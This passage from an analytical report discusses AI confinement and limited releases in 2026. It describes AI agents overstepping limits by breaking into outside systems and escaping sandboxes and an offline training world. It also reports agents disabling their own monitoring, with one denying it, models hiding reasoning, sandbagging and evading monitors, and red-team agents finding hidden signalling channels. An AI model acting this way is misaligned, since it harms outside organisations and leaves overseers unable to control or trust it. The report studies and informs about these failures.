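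The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, shared its statement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

OpenAI came closer to releasing only a verdict on 26 October. It said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, rests on firm mathematical foundations. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. They wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it, so the delay was for accuracy, not confinement. But outsiders could not check the claim or learn from it. An owner who kept Lean proofs in a box and published only the verdicts would create the same problem, because everyone else would have to trust whoever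 had run Lean. Publishing the formal proofs solves this and still requires no network connection for the AI, but it lets thousands of pages of the AI's output leave the box.

### A model behind the classified boundary

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico runs a commercial AI model on a network closed to the public. Its supercomputer Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and graphics chips. Venado spent about a year on unclassified research and then moved to a classified network in 2025, as had always been planned, according to the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes the agreement to install one of its reasoning models on Venado for researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories.

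By 28 August 2025, Venado was running OpenAI's o3. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), Venado's uses included studying how plutonium ages and protecting against biological threats. The acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, said the agency was also using its computers and AI to analyse diagnostic data, design experiments and run its facilities better.

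Without the internet, the model can't look things up online for these researchers. It can't use a paper published last week until somebody brings it into the network, and each new version of the model has to be brought in too. The loss may be small for questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam. Browsing and code together raised o3's score on that exam by only about five points, and code can run inside a closed network. Browsing would be more useful to someone who needed current news or prices.

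Confinement also makes the system more useful to the researchers. They could not paste secret weapons data into the ordinary ChatGPT, but the barrier lets them use a model on that data. Opening the network would add a little convenience but put the secrets at risk, and the government that controls the network would suffer most from a leak. In the cost model, G is small and s is close to 100%, so the government has good reason to keep the network closed.

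However, the boundary was designed to keep secrets from outsiders, not to protect people from the AI. It would stop a model from copying itself over the internet or contacting an accomplice. It does much less to address the Alice argument, because the people who read the model's answers work on nuclear weapons and can act on what they read. A misleading answer about ageing plutonium could do serious damage without leaving the network. Whether an air gap contains an AI depends on what else is inside, which also matters for proposals to air-gap models with strong hacking abilities.

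The Los Alamos case is also weak evidence that a developer would accept confinement for its own product, because OpenAI sold o3 to the public throughout and the classified copy was an extra sale. Scientists doing open research lost the most when Venado moved, and the laboratory planned another AI machine for them in 2026.

### How much demand fits

A confined system can keep most of its value if its output fits through a narrow channel that somebody can check, or if its users are also inside the boundary. Few uses meet the first condition as well as mathematics does. Software comes closest, because a programmer can formally specify what a program should do and ask for a proof that it does so. As in mathematics, the formal statement can be wrong. For example, if the programmer requires a sorting program to return items in order but forgets to require that they be the same items it was given,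 a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

Outside fields like mathematics, where a proof assistant can check a result, checks are slow or need a human judge. When the October manuscripts came out, the economist Kevin Bryan wrote in a post quoted by thezvi that an AI laboratory's first priority should be to do the same for medicine and batteries as fast as possible. A proposed drug has to go through trials, which no proof assistant can replace. Success in mathematics, where the AI's output channel can be narrow, may therefore increase demand for AI in fields where the channel has to be wider.

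According to OpenAI, the US national laboratories have about 15,000 scientists, only some of whom can use Venado. In early 2026 ChatGPT had about 60,000 weekly users for each of those 15,000. Counting users understates what governments might pay, and this count leaves out companies that could run a model on their own networks for their own staff. Business customers provide just over 40% of OpenAI's revenue, which is a rough ceiling on how much of its business could move to such networks. The real figure is probably much lower, because many of those customers want agents that email sales leads or answer the public.

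The OpenAI study of ChatGPT messages suggests that the largest group of users needs only text, which a model without tools could supply. But no program can check whether the model's advice about a job offer is good, and readers outside the boundary are free to act on it. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users each read one 1,000-character answer a week, about 900 gigabytes of unchecked text would cross the boundary weekly, compared with 500 bytes for the verdicts on 4,000 theorems.

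## Internet access during training and testing in 2026

Los Alamos gave up little by keeping its AI model on a closed network, because the scientists who use the model work on that network too. By contrast, researchers at the companies that build frontier models worked far from the data centres, and their models practised on other people's websites. In 2026 several models got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by cutting connections that they had found useful.

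### Why a model in training has connections

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. Each task has an environment, which is the set of files, programs and websites the model can use. An agent that will book flights needs websites to practise on, and the live internet supplies them free, with real pop-ups, broken links and odd layouts. Developers also use live websites to test what a model can do.

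Other connections serve the people who run the training. Researchers use metrics, such as scores and error counts, to see whether the model is improving. Logs record what it did, and authentication services check that a person or program has permission to use a system. OpenAI kept connections for these three purposes after it had started closing others, according to Business Standard. Logs also help staff notice misbehaviour, so cutting every connection to contain a model would make it harder to monitor.

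The number of people involved makes all this harder to secure. In September, an OpenAI security engineer, who posts anonymously but whose job OpenAI has confirmed, wrote that training runs need many kinds of tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly creating, changing and testing environments. In the same post, reported in UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, he complained about people who ask why OpenAI can't simply unplug the model.

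Suppose, to illustrate the effect of scale with made-up numbers, that 2,000 researchers each change one environment a day, and one change in 100,000 accidentally opens a route to the internet. On average, a route would open every 50 days. If a separate barrier around the whole network blocks 99% of these openings, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, one would get through about every 14 years. But a single mistake in the outer barrier could remove most of that protection.

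### The July break-in and the first pause

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Business Standard reports that OpenAI was running the agents without their usual safety guardrails because it expected the test environment to contain them. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed hacking incidents of their own, according to dpa-AFX.

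OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research cluster jobs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then examined the jobs one by one. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the post, as were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet the new security rules.

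OpenAI wrote that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total but estimated the cost of monitoring. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive checks. This adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored models. Bengio accepted that an equally capable guardrail would roughly double the cost. OpenAI's monitoring is much cheaper, but it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, whereas Bengio's guardrail would block a harmful action before it happened.

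OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to tighten confinement. The break-in suggested that its sandboxes were weaker than it had thought, and its next model, Astra, seemed likely to be a much better hacker. Both the estimated probability of an incident and the possible loss had therefore gone up. The pause served OpenAI's interest as well as the public's, but it still shows that a company will interrupt valuable work when the evidence changes.

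### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI also built what it calls an "offline world", in which models in training use a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet. On 20 September a research model found a way out of it through a configuration error and got answers from an outside chatbot.

According to OpenAI's summary, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, the model escaped from the offline world. The restriction had therefore already failed once when OpenAI announced it in detail in October. Many news stories instead present the offline world as OpenAI's response to this escape. OpenAI's summary also settles the date, which IANS's *Rogue AI threat* gives as 2 September.

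Staff received a highest-priority alert less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first answer, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. But the model kept working for nearly two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. The procedure OpenAI had published a month earlier called for staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

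OpenAI abandoned training that model and paused its most advanced training for 11 days, until 1 October. In the cost model, a pause that long would cost about $15 million. The real pause may have cost much more because it delayed research on future models, but OpenAI has not published a figure.

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop a model, called Control Room. The software running each research job must get permission from Control Room before the model produces more output. If staff or the monitoring system order a stop, output ends within 35 seconds. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the delay exists because the software stores each permission briefly. OpenAI accepted that an ordinary technical fault in Control Room could halt its most valuable research, since models in frontier research cannot run until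 the system recovers.

### What models do in the offline world

OpenAI said on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that it would conduct frontier training "with no internet access" because of the current state of alignment research, monitoring, and internet infrastructure security.

Models in training still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. When a model looks for cheap flights, for example, it searches an index of stored pages and clicking a result opens the stored copy, so the airline's website never receives a request. UNN reports that OpenAI also uses simulated versions of the internet.

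A model can learn most of the basic skills it needs from stored web pages, such as choosing search terms, comparing sources and finding the right button on a cluttered page. Last year's prices are good enough for learning to compare prices. Stored pages also stay the same, so researchers can give two models an identical task and compare the results, which is harder on a website that changes every hour.

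A model limited to stored web pages loses the parts of the web that respond. It can't find out whether its payment went through or its booking clashed with somebody else's unless a programmer has built a simulation that provides those responses. OpenAI sells a similar restriction to some customers. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Has A Web Cache* describes an option that limits ChatGPT's searches to pages OpenAI has stored, and ChatGPT can't always tell how old those pages are. OpenAI also warns these customers that stored pages may contain malicious instructions, so the option reduces the danger of prompt injection without removing it.

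A model may also learn to tell offline copies of websites from real ones, for example by noticing stale dates or missing pages. Its good behaviour on the copies is then weaker evidence of how it will behave on real websites. OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September recommend tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, and setting limits beyond which training should not go ahead, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

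Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much ability a model loses by training offline. OpenAI says that the live internet isn't necessary for training or for most testing. If that is true, OpenAI loses little by restricting access, and the pressure to lift the restriction should be weak. This case would fall under the exception to the third premise, in which a system's total value grows but the next channel adds little.

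### The connections that remain

OpenAI's models can't browse the web during training. The training isn't air-gapped, though, because researchers still control the experiments remotely, as Clubic notes. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI can't yet seal its systems off completely, because it needs some external connections to run and monitor its tests.

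OpenAI tested these defences with teams of its own agents, including an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra specialised in hacking. The agents tried to reach the internet, cross internal security boundaries and pass messages between tasks that were meant to be separate. Business Standard reports that they found flaws in "almost every one" of the services OpenAI had kept for metrics, logging and authentication. These flaws gave them limited internet access. Some agents also escaped from the virtual machines that isolated them, and others found hidden ways to signal to each other.

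OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, tightened the network restrictions and added monitoring for hidden signals. It said that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that would set off an alarm, and in September it took hours for anyone to act on an alarm. According to Constantin, OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that it doesn't know about yet.

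The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 300 billion would cost $3 million, which is small for a company with revenue in the tens of billions. OpenAI now requires this kind of testing as part of the safety case for frontier training, the written argument and evidence that a training run can go ahead securely.

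Some of the work also benefits outsiders. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. A sandbox that resists a highly capable hacking agent should also resist ordinary criminals. Companies will pay for that protection whatever they think of AI risk, so research on confinement can earn back part of its cost.

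According to Engadget, OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not specified what those safeguards would be. OpenAI could therefore restore access after real progress in monitoring, or after a competitor released a better browsing agent, and give the same explanation either way. A published test, such as a maximum rate of successful escapes, would make it possible to distinguish the two cases.

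### Anthropic cuts off its tests

Anthropic announced its own restriction on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's post. It extended an existing cutoff to all internal evaluations of its models. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises Anthropic's report explaining why.

In most of the cases, a model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. One model had trouble with a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server, and ran its own commands there to finish the calculation. Another was told to stop before submitting a form but submitted it several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by mistake.

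On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic thought the model was making up sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police department called the delay "unacceptable".

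The same mistakes would have affected nobody if the models had been using a stored copy of these websites. An offline environment protects outsiders from clumsy models as well as hostile ones, even if the developer doesn't notice the mistake in time. OpenAI's alert in September took only 12 minutes because its staff had set up live monitoring for that kind of event. Anthropic found its cases in a review of past activity that it had begun in July, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

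The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic said it would keep the restriction until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. Anthropic stopped running some public evaluations and moved others offline. This is a loss, because companies use public tests to compare their models with competitors' and to advertise them. Anthropic also built tools to detect and block the behaviour that led to the restriction, and these blocked every case in the report. But Anthropic already knew about those cases when it tested the tools, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch mistakes nobody has seen before.

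It also began removing or fixing training environments that had rewarded models for getting around restrictions. This may matter more in the long run than the network cutoff, because a model rewarded for finding loopholes in training will look for them in better barriers too.

The outsiders in these cases were also unusually powerful. Several of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. According to IANS, the incidents led to a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. People put at risk for the sake of an AI system's usefulness usually don't know it and can't object. Here they included a police department and the federal government, so the pressure to tighten confinement was much stronger than usual.

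### Released products still browse

OpenAI's restriction covers models in development. In its October post, the company distinguishes these from the models customers use, which have finished safety training. OpenAI's dots, for example, still work on live websites and in their owners' apps.

OpenAI's employees also use models with much wider access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November policy statement, explains that staff can let a model use the wider internet and the company's messages, code and internal systems. OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring at this stage.

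| Setting at OpenAI | What models can reach | Who loses most if OpenAI cuts access |
|---|---|---|
| Training and most tests | Stored web pages and a few service connections | Researchers, through delay |
| Work for employees | The wider internet, internal messages and code | OpenAI, through lower output |
| Products such as dots | Live websites and customers' apps | Customers, and OpenAI through lost sales |

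Internet access widens as the model becomes more useful. OpenAI has a safety reason for this order, because an untested model is more likely to do something unexpected. Usefulness would also explain the order, since the restriction is strictest where no customer would notice it. If a finished model turned out to be as risky as an unfinished one, usefulness would be the only one of the two explanations that still accounted for the wider access.

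In early October, two agents doing ordinary programming tasks for OpenAI staff weakened the company's monitoring. One switched off alerts to the security team. The other removed its own monitoring software and then denied it. According to Clubic, OpenAI concluded that both agents had considered keeping the safeguards but had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One ran on GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots. OpenAI has not announced an internet cutoff for employees' agents. Anthropic, by contrast, plans to move its internal agents to central, isolated computers, according to UA.News.

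Some customers want their own access restricted, so demand doesn't always push towards more access. OpenAI makes the stored-page search option the default in one ChatGPT configuration for regulated workplaces. A bank that fears leaks may value a restriction that would annoy an ordinary user.

### The open letter of 13 October

In an open letter of 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked all organisations to follow a stricter rule and put AI models with strong hacking abilities behind air gaps. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. dpa-AFX gives a later count of 463 signatories.

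In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, Riehl (2026) quotes David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter. Lie said the group drafted it after talking to people in both AI and computer security, because models were breaking containment during testing.

The letter recommended that organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models adopt highly reliable containment at once and "initially default to air gapping". It also recommended that governments and experts set up an international body to write standards for containment that allows more access than an air gap does, including internet connections. Under the letter's proposal, developers would report security incidents involving containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

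The signatories therefore treated the air gap as temporary. They accepted that people would want these models to have internet access and asked for an agreed way to provide it. This avoids a weakness in many older confinement proposals, which assumed that an owner could refuse access indefinitely.

However, the word "deploy" makes the first recommendation a far greater burden than any step OpenAI or Anthropic took. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as highly capable at hacking, although it withholds the model's full abilities from most customers. If the public version of Astra counts as cyber-capable, an air gap would end dots. Companies could still run the model on closed networks, as Los Alamos does with an earlier one, but OpenAI would lose most of the customers who pay for agents that shop, email and browse. If only the unrestricted version counts, the air gap would mainly affect researchers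 and a small group of security professionals.

Public incident reports would be less of a burden and could improve later decisions. Developers usually make their own estimates of how risky a channel is, and a register of failures would let outsiders check those estimates. But it could also discourage companies from searching for old incidents, since whatever they found would eventually become public. The word "eventually" in the letter reduces this problem a little, because a company would have time to fix a flaw before anybody else read about it.

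### The cost for a company acting alone

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that cutting data centres off from the internet would effectively require research teams to live inside them, in places such as Iowa. He thought this would be a huge overhead and, according to UNN, doubted that the security benefit would justify it for a company acting alone.

The delay from security checks could be worse than the travel. Suppose a researcher adjusts an environment ten times a day, and each change has to pass a 30-minute check before it enters the sealed network. The checks take five hours a day, so she makes fewer changes or looks for a way to avoid the checks. Babcock and colleagues warned that such workarounds defeat air gaps.

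OpenAI compromised by cutting off its models' browsing but keeping a few connections that it could monitor and attack in tests. Its researchers stayed where they were. This removed much of the risk with a fraction of the burden Adler described, so his doubt applies most strongly to removing the remaining connections. OpenAI's agents found flaws in almost all of them, which suggests that removing them would have some benefit, though OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws.

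Adler's objection also depends on the company acting alone. If every developer had to move its researchers to Iowa, none would fall behind the others for that reason. An international standard could require this of all of them, but the letter asked companies to adopt air gaps immediately, before there was an international body to set one. Until then, the most careful developer would lose ground to its rivals.

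The anonymous OpenAI engineer objected on practical grounds, writing that it isn't simple to put a model in a sandbox when thousands of people need to keep changing what is inside it. The events of the following weeks partly support him. OpenAI kept frontier training offline, but this took months of work, two pauses and a large testing programme, and it still couldn't remove every connection. A smaller developer with fewer engineers might find it harder, although it would also have fewer researchers making changes.

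### Engineering failures and existing law

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. According to CNA, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and not existential risks from AI. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers disclaim any expertise in AI, makes a similar argument. It finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

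The September escape fits LeCun's description, since it began with a configuration error. Anthropic also traced some of its models' behaviour to flawed training environments. People can accept this and still support the letter, which blamed "insufficiently sandboxed environments" and asked for better ones. Governments respond to other engineering failures, such as bridge collapses, with building standards.

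LeCun's view weakens the case for the air gap. If the failures were careless, careful engineering might be enough, and cutting off the internet would sacrifice usefulness unnecessarily. OpenAI's experience counts against this. By September, its engineers had spent about two months strengthening their defences after a very public break-in, and a model still got out. In *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, expects that computer security will need years of improvement before it can reliably contain capable models, while the models improve much faster. On that view, a developer should remove connections because it can't count on making them safe in time.

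Another objection is that governments already have the powers they need. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology commissioner, told Reuters a few days before the letter appeared that the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission.

But the companies whose models broke into other organisations' systems are American, and much of the risk arises before a model reaches customers in Europe. The Act also doesn't create the public, international register that the signatories wanted. They argued that voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord six companies had recently signed, are not enough. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate testing and release and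 to collect incident reports, according to Riehl.

### After the October announcements

OpenAI repeated on 18 November that frontier training should have no live internet access. By then it had been training offline for nearly seven weeks since the restart, so the restriction was more than a brief reaction to bad publicity. It had also finished and sold new products in those weeks, which suggests that training offline had not stopped it from competing.

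OpenAI's November statement expressed less confidence in confinement than the October one. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had shown "why we should not rely on sandboxing alone", and it now monitored frontier models in most internal and external uses. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release. OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases, and it was holding back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

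The letter's proposal for public incident reports may have a better chance in the United States after the November elections. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that very large majorities in Congress might support mandatory incident reporting, though the reports would go to Congress, not to an international body. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Even if they all voted for such a law, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

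## Limited releases and safety pledges under competition

Training a model offline doesn't lose a developer any customers, but holding back a finished model might, because a rival may sell something similar the next week. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back their strongest models in 2026 while competing for many of the same business customers. How long they could keep doing so depended on how much they were giving up, which was usually less than it first appears.

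### Claude Mythos Preview and its public version

In April 2026 Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic hadn't trained it for security work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* reports that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

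Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The plan assumed that the ability to find software flaws would spread whatever Anthropic did, so it gave these organisations time to find and patch flaws in their own code before this model, or another like it, became widely available. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon's cloud service admitted only organisations on an approved list, with priority for those whose software affects hundreds of millions of users.

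Limiting the release cost Anthropic money. It sold access only to participants, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and promised them up to $100 million in free use, enough for 800 billion output tokens. But Anthropic may not have had enough computers to serve everybody. When it released the next version in June, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and said it would restore access when capacity allowed. If capacity was just as short in April, Anthropic could not have served everybody anyway, so the limit cost it less than it appears.

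On 9 June, about two months after the limited release, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both use the same underlying model. Separate AI systems called classifiers inspect each request to Fable. If a request concerns hacking or most areas of biology and chemistry, or looks like an attempt to train a competing model on Fable's answers, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported that the older model answered no requests in more than 95% of sessions.

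Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on the speed of the change, since less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release. Anthropic said the safeguards had since become robust enough. As evidence, it reported that outsiders competing for a bounty had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, without finding one. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

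Commercial urgency also shaped the release. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". A crude filter takes less time to build than a precise one, so Anthropic released Fable sooner by accepting a filter that blocked harmless questions from biologists. The demand was real, but the safeguards were new, so this only partly supports Feynman's argument.

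### What stayed restricted

The US government forced both models offline for 18 days in June. Anthropic has otherwise kept offering a filtered model to everyone and an unfiltered one to vetted users. It did so with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and with version 5.2 on 9 November.

By then, the restriction on hacking had lasted seven months, while the restricted ability had become more valuable. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.1 rediscovered 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The restriction held despite this improvement, which counts against the argument from usefulness.

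But Anthropic has widened the group of people who can use the full model. It added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Glasswing and later let security teams apply through a verification programme. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that companies on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without joining that programme, through a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. This product gives more limited access than the model itself, but a list of flaws in a widely used program would also be useful to attackers.

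Anthropic has also made the public model's filter block fewer requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop alone doesn't show whether the filter has become more accurate or more lenient.

The evidence about the model's own behaviour did improve. Anthropic put successive models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But the 5.2 models voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

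### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking under the company's Preparedness Framework. A model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and building working attacks on them, all without human help. In expert tests, Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran its own commands on the computer. It also went from an unprivileged account to full control of a hardened operating system.

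OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. It released the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised access to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers within days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to give them to approved defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It conceded that the restriction would also stop some businesses and government agencies from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

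As with Fable, the developer said better safeguards justified the general release. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the July break-in at Hugging Face. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

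OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI relies partly on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI still put Astra on sale, monitoring all its tool use at "significant compute cost".

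Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI released Astra. Competition may have influenced OpenAI's timing, but a launch takes weeks to prepare, so the closeness of the dates is weak evidence that it did.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had scrapped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests because it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond its task (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026). OpenAI also said the model wasn't good enough at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

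Scrapping the model was a stricter decision than limiting its release, but OpenAI still had other models and products to sell. GPT-6 Astra remained available, and a day after the news OpenAI launched dots, which run on it. OpenAI also launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That was a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price, according to figures in ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*. In the next generation, OpenAI found that Sol came within half a point of Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. If GPT-6.1 Sol would have come as close to the scrapped model, many customers lost very little.

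A replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after the report. OpenAI's safety report on it, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes its results on most alignment tests as similar to GPT-6 Astra's. But GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, since the comparison is with GPT-6. It was also better at evading monitoring in some tests, and it was the first model OpenAI had released to reach the "High" level for helping to improve AI.

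OpenAI was under heavy commercial pressure both in September, when it scrapped GPT-6.1, and in November, when it released GPT-6.2. Bloomberg notes that in November Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The simplest explanation for the different decisions is that GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had failed, but outsiders could confirm this only if OpenAI published the two models' results side by side.

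Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but that such decisions shouldn't be up to a private company. The same managers could decide differently next time, and no law would stop them.

### How long the limits lasted

| What the developer held back | Who had access | How long | Why the limit ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Over 50 organisations, later about 150 more | About two months | Anthropic said new safeguards allowed a filtered public version |
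| Mythos models' full hacking abilities | Vetted organisations | Seven months by November 2026 | It hadn't ended, though more users could qualify |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations | Days, after several weeks' delay | OpenAI said its safeguards were sufficient |
| GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities | Testers, then approved defenders | From 3 September | OpenAI planned wider access for defenders, with no date for a general release |
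| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release | Replaced after 50 days | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead, without a published comparison of the two |

Neither developer said it had lifted a limit because a rival had caught up, but each would have had little reason to say so, and the rivals were very close. In Anthropic's own comparison from November, Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on most tests, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% to Fable's 51.4% on a test of business workflows. It is harder to tell who leads in hacking. Anthropic lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on one benchmark, but the two scores are based on different tasks.

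Prices give a better idea of what a developer loses by waiting. Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview in April, $50 for Mythos 5 in June and $40 for Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI cut Astra's price from $50 to $40 eight days after Anthropic's November cut. A developer that had kept a model off the market from April to November would then have faced prices about two-thirds lower and rivals with newer models. Cheaper computing may explain part of the fall, but the developer would still have missed the high prices.

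Both companies withheld hacking from their general releases, and Anthropic also withheld much of biology, but they sold almost everything else. In the cost model from the first section, the withheld capabilities correspond to a channel with a small gain, G, and a very large possible loss, L. Few customers need to break into a hardened browser, and those with good reasons can apply for access, so the developer keeps much of that revenue too. The limits on hacking are therefore evidence that developers can keep a restriction under competition, but only for a small part of what their models can do.

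### OpenAI's clause about rivals

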